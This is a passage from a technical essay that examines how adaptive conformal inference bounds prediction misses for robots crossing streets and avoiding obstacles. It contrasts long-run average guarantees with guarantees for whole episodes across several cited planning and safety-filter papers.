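The first of the proof's two parts shows that the level δ_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If δ_t is below zero, the region is infinite, so the step is a hit and the level rises. Only a miss at a level of zero or more can take it below zero, and a miss lowers it by less than γ, so the level never falls below −γ. Similarly, a level above one gives an empty region, so the step is a miss and the level falls, which means it never exceeds 1 + γ.

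The second part adds up the updates. Let M be the number of misses in T steps. Then

δ_{T+1} = δ_1 + γ(Tδ − M), so M = Tδ + (δ_1 − δ_{T+1})/γ.

Since δ_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ,

Tδ − (1 − δ_1)/γ − 1 ≤ M ≤ Tδ + δ_1/γ + 1.

Dividing by T shows that the share of misses approaches δ as T grows.

The guarantee is strong over long runs. If the robot makes 1,000 crossings, or 60,000 steps, and carries its level over from one crossing to the next, the settings above guarantee between 2,904 and 3,006 misses, or 4.84% to 5.01% of all steps. This holds for every possible sequence of errors, including when the weather changes, the predictor breaks, or pedestrians react to the robot or try to defeat it.

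Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on stock-market volatility against a version that kept the level fixed, measuring coverage over moving two-year windows. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed version's coverage fell far below its 90% target during the 2008 financial crisis, while ACI's stayed as close to the target as it would have if its misses had been independent.

### What the average implies for one crossing

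The probability of at least one miss is at most the expected number of misses, by the union bound. For ACI this gives

P(at least one miss in T steps) ≤ Tδ + δ_1/γ + 1.

The right-hand side is always greater than 1, because the last term is 1 and the others cannot be negative for a starting level between 0 and 1. Combining the theorem with a union bound therefore gives no useful claim about an episode for any δ, γ and T. For 60 steps with the settings above, the bound is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 misses.

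A closer count reduces this to eight, because a miss lowers the level by γ(1 − δ) rather than by γ. Eight misses can occur, for example at steps 1 to 6, 23 and 43. Raising γ to 0.1 lowers the bound to 4.5, and starting at level zero lowers it to 4. With the learning rate of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the bound is 14.

A better proof could not fix this, because the theorem covers every sequence, including those in which the first error of each crossing is larger than the radius. On such a sequence, the probability of a miss in a crossing is 1. Any rule that gives a finite region at some step has the same problem unless its designers assume something about the data.

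Both extreme patterns from the discussion of per-step coverage are possible under ACI. In the first, the pedestrian breaks her stride every 20 steps, so every crossing has three misses. The level rises by 0.0095 over 19 hits and falls by the same amount at the miss. In the second, the robot makes 19 crossings without a miss, then one in which all 60 steps are misses. The level climbs from 0.05 to 0.62 during the clean crossings and returns to 0.05 during the bad one.

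The second pattern shows a danger of the rule itself. Suppose the street is quiet during the 19 clean crossings and every error is 6 cm. With the fixed quantiles of the ten-step example, the radius shrinks from 0.40 m to about 6 cm. If every error in the twentieth crossing is then 0.39 m, the adapted radius misses the pedestrian at all 60 steps, although the original radius would have contained her throughout. Quantiles from a window of recent errors would grow sooner, but they too would start the hard crossing at 6 cm.

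Even a predictor that never makes a noticeable error will eventually miss, because the lower bound on M is above zero once T exceeds 1,920 (32 crossings). In the original form of the algorithm, if a robot has no misses, its level rises until it passes 1 at step 1,902. The region is then empty, which forces a miss.

Engineers can avoid this by capping the level at 0.05, so the region never becomes smaller than it was at the start. The cap can only lower the level, so the upper bound on misses still holds. It also limits every crossing to eight misses, because no crossing can start at a level above 0.05. Resetting the level to 0.05 before each crossing gives the same limit but weakens the long-run guarantee, because every crossing could then have eight misses, or 13% of all steps.

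Some newer rules need no learning rate, but this does not help over a short episode. In *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) derive a finite-time bound for an earlier rule of this kind. If errors never exceed 1 m, this bound allows up to 33 misses in 60 steps at δ = 0.05. They also propose a new rule with tighter bounds, but its guarantee also concerns the average.

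### Right on average with useless regions

A rule can meet the long-run target without using the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* gives the example of a rule that sets the largest possible radius for a fraction 1 − δ of the steps and a radius of zero for the rest.

 

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) also describes a variant in which the two radii alternate, so that average coverage is close to the target at any time. On the street, the region could cover the whole road for 19 steps, during which the robot cannot move, and then have no margin for one step. Coverage would be 95%, but the robot would move only during the unprotected steps.

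The paper rules out such methods by also requiring low regret. Regret is the method's total loss minus that of the best fixed radius, where the loss penalises both misses and unnecessary width. The alternating rule has high regret. But Liu and colleagues point out that low regret does not ensure coverage either. If every error equals S, a radius of S + 1/√t has low regret and never misses, so its miss rate does not approach δ. They prove that low linearized regret, a stricter condition, does ensure coverage. These measures are all sums over many steps, however, so three bad steps in a crossing hardly change them.

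### When a miss does no harm

A robot whose prediction regions miss 5% of the time can still have a good safety record, since many misses happen far from the robot. Suppose a share h of all misses leads to a violation. A crossing has three misses on average in the long run, so if the planner always respects the regions, the share of crossings with a violation is at most 3h. This bound is 5% or lower only if at most one miss in 60 leads to a violation.

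ACI gives no information about h. The engineers have to estimate h from data, and its value depends on the planner. A planner that takes the shortest permitted path often passes along the edge of a region, where even a small miss in the wrong direction is a violation.

### A drone and a frisbee

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) brought ACI into robot planning in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*. They wanted to allow for pedestrians who react to the robot, which changes the distribution of their movements. Their method calibrates on past errors from the current run, so it needs no previously recorded episodes.

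The planner looks H steps ahead and keeps a separate level for each number of steps ahead. A ten-step forecast cannot be checked until ten steps later, so the method updates the ten-step level with the error of the forecast made ten steps ago. The planner uses the resulting radii as Lindemann and colleagues' earlier planner does, so only the one-step-ahead errors matter for the theorem.

The paper's problem statement and its theorem differ in an important way. The problem is to find controls such that

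P(c(x_t, Y_t) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ for all t,

which is a claim about each time step. The theorem states that

(1/T) × [P(c(x_1, Y_1) ≥ 0) + … + P(c(x_T, Y_T) ≥ 0)] ≥ 1 − δ − (δ_0 + γ)/(Tγ),

where δ_0 is the starting level. This is a claim about the average over time. For a 60-step crossing with δ_0 = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, it guarantees an average of 0.85, which allows nine expected violations. Even after the last term has vanished, one step in 20 could have a safety probability of zero. The theorem therefore does not solve the stated problem, which is itself weaker than a claim about a whole episode.

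*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds on this method and defines its safety goal as a long-run average, which matches the guarantee. In the paper's worked example, the learning rate is 0.0008 and the radius comes from the last 30 errors. At any level from 1/31 up to 2/31, the radius is the largest of those 30 errors. Starting from a level of 0.05, it would take 24 misses in a row for the level to change the radius, so over a short run nearly all the adaptation comes from the window of recent errors.

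Dixit and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated drone that had to dodge a thrown frisbee. They ran 1,000 simulations for each value of δ, using a version of ACI that combines ten learning rates. They compared it with bootstrap resampling and a Kalman filter with normally distributed errors, which are two other ways of estimating uncertainty.

| Method | δ | Feasible runs | Frisbee avoided in feasible runs | Average closest distance |
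|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive regions | 0.025 | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.91 |
| Bootstrap | 0.025 | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| Kalman filter | 0.025 | 97.1% | 100% | 5.27 |
| Adaptive regions | 0.05 | 80.9% | 100% | 2.74 |
| Bootstrap | 0.05 | 90.3% | 100% | 4.97 |
| Kalman filter | 0.05 | 97.6% | 100% | 4.25 |

The less conservative adaptive regions let the drone pass much closer to the frisbee, as Dixit and colleagues intended. But at δ = 0.025 the planner had no feasible solution in about 162 of the 1,000 runs. The success rate excludes these runs, and the theorem does not apply to them because it assumes a solution at every step. Only 83.1% of all runs were both feasible and successful, compared with 97.1% for the Kalman filter. Dixit and colleagues attribute the infeasible runs to sudden jumps in region size when the learning rate is too high, and suggest adding a backup controller.

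In practice, they also changed the rule to keep the level between 0 and 1 and cap the radius at the largest physically possible error. The limit at 1 is harmless, but the limit at 0 can break the rule's guarantee because it cancels part of the correction after a miss. With 1,000 past errors, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss at level 0.001 should lower the level to −0.0085, after which the next 19 steps would be hits. With the limit, the level returns to 0.001 after only two hits and the next miss can follow, so a third of all steps could be misses indefinitely. Capping the radius but letting the level go below zero avoids the problem.

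### Learned safety filters

Work from 2026 makes a stronger case for adaptive methods, partly because some of its claims are more modest. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies ACI to a safety filter, which leaves a task controller in charge as long as its actions look safe and otherwise switches to a more cautious controller. In this paper, the filter uses a neural network to rate the safety of each situation. The network can be badly wrong in situations that were rare in training, so a fixed switching threshold is unreliable.

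ACoFi compares the predicted rating of each action with the rating the network gives once the result is visible. If predictions have been too optimistic, the threshold rises and the filter switches sooner. The theorem limits the long-run share of steps on which the new rating falls below its predicted lower bound.

Huriot and colleagues call this "a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee". They expect the filter to keep its adapted threshold from one task to the next, so that early tasks calibrate it for later ones, and they apply the guarantee to the "aggregate deployment horizon" rather than to a single task. They also argue that a bad rating need not lead to failure, because the rating is only an approximation and the cautious controller may still recover, though they do not certify that controller as safe.

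In one experiment, a simulated car used only camera images to drive to goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The figures are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. A step is unsafe if its rating is below zero.

| Controller | Unsafe steps per run | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| Task controller alone | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, target miss rate 0.5 | 54.1 | 0.96 |
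| ACoFi, target miss rate 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

ACoFi had a seventh as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold but reached about 30% fewer goals. This is good evidence that adaptation helps when a learned model is wrong. However, 2% of steps were still unsafe, or about 20 in a typical run, so a low average rate does not mean that a whole episode is safe.

From the limit on all steps, they infer that at least a share 1 − α of the steps under the task controller will be safe, where α is the target miss rate. This does not follow, because the misses could all fall on those steps. With α = 0.1, the task controller drove for about 537 of the 1,000 steps, so up to 19% of its steps could be unsafe without contradicting the theorem.

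### Covering several steps at once

In *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, Cherenson and Panagou extend the long-run guarantee from single steps to whole planning windows. Their controller needs a limit on the disturbance, such as wind, that holds throughout the next P steps. They can't check whether the limit held until those P steps are over, so they keep P separate thresholds and update them in turn, each one every P steps. In the long run, a fraction 1 − δ of the windows is safe from beginning to end, provided the controller always finds a solution and the disturbance changes no faster than a known rate.

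This moves "for all t" inside the probability, at least within a window. A crossing consists of six windows of 10 steps. If 5% of windows fail in the long run, at most 30% of crossings contain a failure. The same calculation with 60 single steps, each failing 5% of the time, gives a useless bound of 300%.

If the window is the whole crossing and the rule updates once per crossing, the sum in the proof runs over crossings. With δ = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and a starting level of 0.05, at most 56 of 1,000 crossings would contain a miss, whatever the pedestrians do. This is a meaningful guarantee for an operator responsible for a whole fleet, but it gives no probability of a miss on the next crossing, since nothing prevents that crossing from being one of the 56.

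The staggered method learns slowly. In the simulation, a quadcopter flew between obstacles in changing wind for five seconds. With 20 updates per second and windows of 10 steps, each threshold changed only about nine times. The limits held 98.77% of the time against a target of 90%, and the quadcopter passed through a narrow gap. With a different method of estimating the disturbance, the limits held only 50% of the time and the quadcopter hit an obstacle. Each result comes from a single flight, which is too short for a long-run theorem to explain the result.

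### Late feedback

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse what such delays cost. If the robot learns the outcome of a forecast only τ steps later, the rule splits into τ independent sequences that take turns. Each sequence has its own level, and the bound on the total number of misses becomes

M ≤ Tδ + τ(δ_1/γ + 1).

For the street crossing with a delay of 10 steps, this is 63, more than the number of steps. Each of the 10 sequences makes six forecasts during the crossing, and a level of 0.05 allows six misses in a row, so all 60 regions could miss before the rule makes any of them infinite.

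El Halabi and Brandt also extend a single-step result by Gibbs and Candès. That result assumes the data come from a stationary process with a hidden state, and it bounds the average squared difference between the miss probability at a step and its target. If conditions never change and the miss probability moves one for one with the level, the bound with γ = 0.01 still allows a typical deviation of 0.07, which is larger than the target of 0.05.

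They recommend checking the worst stretch of a run as well as its average. They measure the largest difference between the miss rate and its target in any window of a given length, using windows of 100 and 250 steps. Engineers could use 60-step windows to see whether the misses cluster within crossings.

### Navigating crowds

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of feasible plans that Dixit and colleagues encountered. Its planner first looks for a good path with the distance constraint relaxed, then checks that path against the adaptive regions. If the path fails, the planner checks alternatives such as slowing down, turning or braking. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway and records a step without a certified action.

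Their theorem counts these steps instead of assuming that they never occur:

share of steps with a violation ≤ δ + r_T + share of steps with an undetected pedestrian or no certified action.

The term r_T shrinks slowly towards zero as the run gets longer. If the constant that controls the correction for accumulated misses is 1, r_T is 0.43 after one 60-step crossing and 0.14 after 1,000 crossings, when the corresponding term for ACI is 0.0001. The theorem treats feasibility more realistically, but its coverage guarantee is much weaker.

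The simulations covered three patterns of pedestrian traffic and three crowd sizes, with 10 runs of each combination. The robot reached its goal in at least 80% of the runs in every setting. It had two collisions in the 90 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% per run. The planner based on Dixit and colleagues' method was often too cautious to finish. With eight pedestrians walking towards the robot, most of its runs timed out and none reached the goal. In a separate test under a distribution shift, its regions repeatedly became infinite.

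Unlike the theorem, these collision counts are direct evidence about episodes. But they apply to crowds like those in the simulator, so relying on them for the next episode means assuming its crowd is similar, which the theorem does not require.

### Whether a long-run average is enough

In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland and colleagues call such guarantees weaker, only asymptotic, and "insufficient in safety-critical applications such as self-driving cars". Three of the paper's four authors, Cleaveland, Lindemann and Pappas, had also worked on the drone paper.

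The bound on misses holds after any number of steps, so calling the guarantee "only asymptotic" is not quite fair. But the conclusion is right for claims about an episode, since the bound always allows at least one miss. A long-run average also lets later hits make up for earlier misses, which is reasonable for discomfort or delays but not for a serious collision. There may be no later steps after the collision, and 19 good ones would not make up for it anyway.

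Cleaveland and colleagues' alternative has its own weakness, because its guarantee depends on exchangeability. If pedestrians start to behave differently, the guarantee no longer holds, and the method gives no sign of this, whereas an adaptive rule enlarges its regions after misses. Some researchers therefore add recorded trajectories to an adaptive method, which gives it a guarantee for the episode while conditions match the recordings and still lets it respond when they change.

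## Adding whole-trajectory calibration to an adaptive method

One way to combine the two is to run ACI within each crossing and use the recorded crossings to find how much wider its regions need to be. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia, 2024) presents a version of this called CAFHT, designed for populations in which some people, such as small children or drunk adults, are much harder to predict than others. A radius fixed in advance is the same for everyone, whereas ACI's radius grows once a pedestrian proves hard to predict.

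For the street crossing, the method works as follows.

1. Choose ACI's learning rate, target and starting level without looking at the 1,000 calibration crossings.
2. Run ACI on each calibration crossing as if it were happening live. This gives a radius C_t at every step, which depends only on the settings and on earlier errors in the same crossing.
3. Record the largest distance by which the pedestrian was outside her region, S = max over t of max(0, R_t − C_t). A crossing without a miss scores zero.
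4. Sort the 1,000 scores and take the 951st smallest as Q.
5. In a new crossing, run ACI in the same way and use a disc of radius C_t + Q at each step.

In the last step, ACI must still count misses of its own narrower regions. If it counted only misses of the widened ones, it would shrink its regions more often than it did during calibration, and Q would no longer be the right margin. ACI must also start every crossing at the same level, because carrying the level over would make each score depend on earlier crossings.

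### Why ACI's settings do not affect the guarantee

Since Q is never negative,

R_t ≤ C_t + Q for all t ⇔ max(0, R_t − C_t) ≤ Q for all t ⇔ S ≤ Q.

As with the maximum score, the ranking argument then gives

P(R_t ≤ C_t + Q for all t) = P(S ≤ Q) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is trajectory-level coverage. The proof requires only that ACI's settings are fixed in advance and that it treats every crossing alike. Weisman and colleagues rely on the same condition for their Kalman filters. The bound includes neither ACI's learning rate nor its target miss rate. Engineers could run ACI with a target miss rate of 20% and still get 95% coverage of whole crossings, because Q would be larger. Zhou and colleagues also tried a different adaptive rule, conformal PID, with the same guarantee. If C_t were zero at every step, the method would reduce to the maximum score with equal weights.

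The settings do affect the size of the regions. ACI takes its quantiles from errors in the current trajectory, so it has almost no data in the first few steps, and a very narrow first region can produce the largest score in the trajectory. Zhou and colleagues therefore start each trajectory with five artificial errors, drawn at random from the range of errors in the training data.

### An example with nine crossings

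Suppose the engineers have only nine recorded crossings and accept a failure probability of 0.20. The rule then takes the 8th smallest score, since 10 × 0.8 = 8. The table shows the worst step of each crossing. Crossing H is the ten-step ACI example, whose worst miss came at step 3, and the other numbers are invented.

| Crossing | ACI radius | Error | Distance outside the region | Distance relative to the radius |
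|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 m | 0.18 m | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 m | 0.22 m | 0.02 m | 10% |
| C | 0.25 m | 0.30 m | 0.05 m | 20% |
| D | 0.20 m | 0.26 m | 0.06 m | 30% |
| E | 0.20 m | 0.28 m | 0.08 m | 40% |
| F | 0.30 m | 0.40 m | 0.10 m | 33% |
| G | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 0.15 m | 50% |
| H | 0.40 m | 0.62 m | 0.22 m | 55% |
| I | 0.60 m | 1.05 m | 0.45 m | 75% |

The 8th smallest distance is 0.22 m, so the robot adds 0.22 m to ACI's radius at every step of the next crossing. Eight of the nine recorded crossings stay within regions widened by this much, and the next one does so with probability at least 8/10.

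The last column gives an alternative score, which Zhou and colleagues prefer. Its 8th smallest value is 55%, so the robot multiplies each ACI radius by 1.55. The proof is the same, but the margin now grows with the difficulty of the crossing. When ACI's radius is 0.20 m, the fixed margin enlarges it to 0.42 m and the relative margin to 0.31 m. When ACI's radius is 0.60 m, the enlarged radii are 0.82 m and 0.93 m.

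### Choosing the learning rate

Calibrating with several learning rates and keeping the one that gives the narrowest regions breaks exchangeability, just as choosing the weights on the calibration crossings does. Q may be small because the learning rate is good or because it happens to suit those crossings.

An extreme case shows how much this can reduce coverage. Suppose the engineers have 19 calibration crossings and δ = 0.05, so Q is the largest score. They try 18 learning rates, about as many as Zhou and colleagues did, and all of them give ACI regions of the same size but unrelated scores. If they keep the rate with the smallest Q, a new crossing contains a miss with probability 17% instead of 5%. With 1,000 calibration crossings, the probability would be a little over 6%. In practice, scores for neighbouring learning rates are closely related, so the loss should be smaller, but the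 proof of 95% coverage no longer holds.

Zhou and colleagues offer two remedies, both based on earlier work on selecting among conformal methods. *Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021) compared returning the narrowest of several sets with recomputing the chosen set on fresh data. The simpler remedy splits the calibration crossings at random and uses one part to pick the learning rate with the smallest average width and the other to compute Q. With an even split, the engineers would calibrate on 500 crossings and take the 476th smallest score.

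The other remedy uses all the crossings for both purposes and makes Q stricter. With L candidate learning rates, selection can lower the guaranteed coverage by roughly

(√(ln(2L)/2) + c)/√K,

where c is a constant that depends on L and is usually below 1/3. For 18 candidates and 1,000 crossings, this is 0.044, so the engineers would have to calibrate at a failure probability of about 0.007 to guarantee 0.05. A second bound allows about 0.02 in this case, and the method uses whichever is less strict. Q would then be roughly the 980th smallest score instead of the 951st. In an experiment with simulated pedestrians and a 90% target, this version covered 96.2% of trajectories, while the version with a split covered 91.1% and had regions 13% narrower.

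*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) offers another remedy, which is to make the selection stable so that it depends less on the data. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) avoids splitting the data by using full conformal prediction, which treats the new point like the recorded ones. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) mentions online methods based on betting that have no learning rate. One of these could replace ACI inside CAFHT, leaving no learning rate to select.

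### Coverage of hard trajectories

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on artificial trajectories of 100 steps with noise that grew over time. In 10% of the trajectories, the noise variance was ten times as large, and the methods had no information about which ones. They used 1,500 trajectories to train the forecaster and 500 for calibration. CAFHT, with relative margins, used half of the 500 to choose its learning rate. The results are averages over 100 repetitions with 500 test trajectories each. A width of 2 spans the whole range of the data.

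| Target | Method | Trajectories without a miss | Hard trajectories without a miss | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ACI alone | 0% | 0% | 0.063 |
| 90% | Union bound | 100% | 99.5% | 2.000 |
| 90% | Normalised maximum score | 90.3% | 6.0% | 0.308 |
| 90% | CAFHT | 89.9% | 65.6% | 0.163 |
| 95% | Union bound | 99.9% | 99.3% | 2.000 |
| 95% | Normalised maximum score | 95.0% | 51.1% | 0.516 |
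| 95% | CAFHT | 95.3% | 74.9% | 0.203 |

ACI alone missed at least one step in every trajectory, as expected for a rule designed to miss 10 steps in 100. The normalised maximum score reached 90% coverage by covering nearly all the easy trajectories and almost none of the hard ones. To reach 95%, it had to cover half of the hard ones. This widened the regions for every trajectory and raised their average width by two thirds. CAFHT covered more of the hard trajectories with much narrower regions. But at the 95% target, a quarter of the hard trajectories still contained a miss, and no theorem limits that share.

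The union bound's result is less informative. The bound needs 999 calibration trajectories here and had only 500, so its regions were infinite. The reported width was still 2.000 with 2,500 trajectories, which should have been enough, so the implementation was probably stricter than the union bound requires. This makes the normalised maximum the fairer comparison.

CAFHT also needs time to adapt. At the 90% target, it covered 13.6% of hard trajectories when they were 5 steps long, 39.6% at 25 steps and 54.8% at 50. With 5 steps, its regions were no narrower than those of the normalised maximum.

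The second experiment used 1,291 pedestrians from the ORCA simulator over 20 steps, with extra noise for 10% of them. Both methods met the 90% target.

| Noise variance of hard pedestrians relative to the rest | Hard pedestrians covered, normalised maximum | Hard pedestrians covered, CAFHT | Width, normalised maximum | Width, CAFHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 90.1% | 91.2% | 0.172 | 0.201 |
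| 2 | 29.6% | 64.9% | 0.204 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 49.2% | 0.247 | 0.232 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 41.1% | 0.295 | 0.244 |

When all pedestrians were equally predictable, adaptation made the regions 17% wider with no benefit. It narrowed them only once the hard pedestrians' noise variance reached about 2.5 times that of the others. Much of the benefit came from the relative margin. At a variance ratio of 3, replacing it with a fixed margin lowered coverage of the hard pedestrians from 49.2% to 25.9%, at nearly the same width.

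### Capping the adaptive radius

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal also combine ACI with recorded trajectories, but they use the recordings to limit the radius instead of widening it. Their robots rely on a world model, a neural network that predicts how a compressed description of the robot's surroundings will change. After each observation, the method measures the error in the last prediction, and ACI sets the radius from these errors. The safety filter then judges each action by the worst state within that radius of the next prediction. If the radius is very large, the worst state may be impossible, so the method caps the radius.

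In their simulations of a robot arm, Cao and Bansal computed the 90% quantile of the step errors in each of 100 calibration trajectories, then used the 95% quantile of these 100 values as the cap. With probability 95%, a new episode therefore has errors above the cap in at most 10% of its steps.

An error larger than the capped radius is larger than either ACI's radius or the cap. The number of misses is therefore at most the number for ACI plus the number of errors above the cap. If a is the share of steps allowed above the cap (here 10%), then with probability 95%

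share of steps with a miss ≤ δ + a + (max(δ, 1 − δ) + γ)/(Tγ).

The simulations used δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.05. For an episode of 60 steps, these settings give the following guarantees.

| Rule | Guaranteed limit on misses in 60 steps | Probability that the limit holds | Radius always finite |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | 29 | 100% | no |
| ACI with the cap | 35 | 95% | yes |
| The cap as a fixed radius | 6 | 95% | yes |
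| CAFHT with a 95% target | 0 | 95% | no |

The closer count from the discussion of ACI would lower the first two limits to 16 and 22. Either way, the capped method has the weaker limit on misses. But its theorem is stronger than ACI's in another way, because ACI's limit counts steps with an infinite region as hits, and a robot cannot use such a region. If engineers cut off ACI's radius at an arbitrary value, they would have no guaranteed limit on misses.

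The third row is stricter than the second because the capped radius never exceeds the cap and is often smaller. Adaptation gives the robot more freedom when the model is accurate but weakens the guarantee, and neither version rules out a miss during the episode.

Engineers could combine the two methods. CAFHT accepts any rule fixed in advance, so they could set the cap using separate recordings, run the capped rule on the calibration crossings and widen its regions by the resulting Q. The regions would then be finite and cover the whole crossing with 95% probability.

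The experiments are stronger evidence for the filter than the theorem is. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error rose immediately, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle. The car crashed under ACoFi, the adaptive filter of Huriot and colleagues, which compares two safety ratings based on the same world model. These ratings can agree even when both are wrong.

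Cao and Bansal replayed recorded successes and failures in 480 runs on a real robot arm that threw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were delayed by ten steps, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. But for this robot they set both the share of steps above the cap and the chance of exceeding that share to 25%. Even for an endless episode, the theorem would allow misses in 45% of steps, and it would not limit misses in a quarter of episodes. They acknowledge that their method "does not provide formal safety guarantees".

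### What remains when conditions change

CAFHT's guarantee for an episode requires recorded trajectories that are exchangeable with the next trajectory, which is the assumption ACI was designed to avoid. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) describes the same trade-off between ACI and methods that need recorded trajectories. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* derives joint regions from a single series, but only by assuming the series is stationary.

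Zhou and colleagues measured what happens when the assumption fails. They calibrated on artificial trajectories of which 10% were hard, and tested on sets with a larger share. When half of the test trajectories were hard, CAFHT covered 79.5% of all trajectories and the normalised maximum 53.0%, against a target of 90%. When 90% were hard, the figures were 69.2% and 15.2%. Adaptation helped less when the noise was constant over time. With half of the trajectories hard, CAFHT then covered 62.4% and the normalised maximum 52.6%.

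Without exchangeability, only ACI's limit on the number of misses still holds. The widened regions contain ACI's regions, so they cannot miss more often. Zhou and colleagues write that the share of misses still approaches ACI's target, but because widening a region can remove misses, they show only that the share ends up no higher than the target.

Because CAFHT resets ACI's level before each crossing, this is the loose limit of eight misses per crossing, or 13% of all steps. An operator who also wants the long-run rate of 5% could run a second copy of ACI that carries its level over from one crossing to the next, and use the larger of the two regions at each step. The larger region contains the other, so it would cover whole crossings with probability 95% while conditions match the recordings, and its long-run miss rate would be at most 5% even if conditions change.

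## Keeping the guarantee valid once the controller acts on it

Trajectory-level coverage concerns only prediction errors. The guarantee can fail when the robot plans its path around the prediction regions, because there may be no path around them, or because the robot's movements may change the errors that the regions have to contain.

### When the planner finds no plan

The planning theorems assume that a solution always exists. If none exists, the solver reports the failure, unless engineers have added slack variables. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, point out that any positive slack removes their guarantee, so the robot should log every step where slack is positive.

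The share of crossings with such a step adds to the failure probability. In the frisbee experiment that share was 19%, so even trajectory-level regions with δ = 0.05 would only bound the failure probability at 0.24. Lowering δ may not help, because it enlarges the regions, which makes such steps more common.

A better remedy is to keep a safe manoeuvre in reserve. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) does this for vehicles that park using camera images. A neural network predicts the motion that a sequence of actions would cause, and a maximum score over the whole sequence gives the margin around that motion. Each planning cycle works as follows.

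1. Start from a backup plan that passes the safety check and ends with the vehicle at rest.
2. Take the first action of the planner's new proposal, let the vehicle brake after it, and check every state within the margin. Then do the same with the first two actions, the first three, and so on.
3. Stop at the first sequence that fails, and keep the last one that passed.
4. Carry out the first action of that sequence. The rest becomes the backup for the next cycle.

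A useless proposal then hinders progress but does not compromise safety. In 288 simulated trials, Kim and colleagues observed no violations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The vehicle parked in 84% of trials with a car, 82% with a tractor-trailer and 99% with a car in a photorealistic scene. The remaining trials ended safely without parking, which is what happens in this design when good plans are lacking. Without the shield, 34% of the tractor-trailer trials were unsafe.

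The theorem applies only to one returned sequence carried out to the end without replanning, but in the experiment the robot replans as new images arrive. With each image, the network makes a new prediction with a new margin around it, and the backup from the old sequence can fail the new check. The robot could then finish the old sequence, which passed its own check. But each sequence has its own 5% failure probability, and this risk can add up over a manoeuvre. One of the parking manoeuvres took 25 seconds, or about 127 cycles.

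Braking is also a good backup only if standing still is safe. Kim and colleagues assume that the obstacles do not move. A robot that stops in the middle of a street may be in somebody's way, so it might have to return to the kerb as its backup.

### Lowering the confidence level to keep a plan feasible

Engineers can also restore feasibility by shrinking the regions. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lets the confidence level vary along the path. Its global planner searches over places, times and confidence levels, and rejects only states below a minimum level. Its local planner replans as it receives new observations, and lowers the required level linearly from the first step of each plan to the last, because predictions further ahead are less certain and the large regions they would need would block every path.

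The level at one step then says little about the crossing. If c_t is the level at step t, their theorem gives

P(safe at every checked step) ≥ 1 − Σ (1 − c_t),

which is the union bound again. For a 60-step plan whose level falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the sum is 6.3 and the bound is useless. A robot that replans and carries out only first steps, each at 0.99, still has a sum of 0.60. The local planner does not meet the theorem's assumption in any case, because it sets its regions with an adaptive rule that controls only the average over time.

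Even with trajectory-level calibration, the guarantee could still fail because the planner picks the coverage level after seeing the situation. Suppose the robot uses a level of 0.99 on an open street, which is 80% of crossings, and 0.80 in a crowd. The average level is 0.952, which suggests a miss rate of 4.8%. But coverage at level 0.80 is an average over all crossings, and people in crowds may be harder to predict. If the crowded crossings are exactly the 20% with the largest errors, every one of them contains a miss, and the overall miss rate is 20%.

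If the planner chooses the coverage level, the guarantee still holds at the lowest level it is allowed to choose. Regions at higher levels contain the region at the lowest level, so any miss at a higher level is also a miss at the lowest. Engineers who need 95% coverage for the whole crossing can therefore let the planner choose any level of at least 0.95. They can log the chosen levels to check whether they drop just when the street is busy.

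### Choosing the best of many plans

If pedestrians ignore the robot, the number of plans it compares does not affect the guarantee. When the regions contain the pedestrians, every plan that avoids the regions is safe.

Selecting a plan from many candidates matters when the prediction depends on the plan, as it does for a learned model of the robot's own motion. Kim and colleagues' planner examines between 960 and 3,840 candidates per cycle, depending on the task. They calibrated on one recorded action sequence per trajectory and state that the resulting coverage does not hold simultaneously for all candidates. To apply it to the chosen plan, they have to assume that this plan is exchangeable with the recorded ones.

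Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 100 candidate plans would come too close to an obstacle. Such a plan can pass the check only if its prediction error exceeds the calibrated margin, which happens with probability at most 5%. If the errors are independent and each has exactly this probability, at least one plan passes in 99.4% of such scenes, and the planner then picks an unsafe plan. Errors of similar plans are usually related, so the real figure should be lower, but the check still favours plans whose error the model underestimates.

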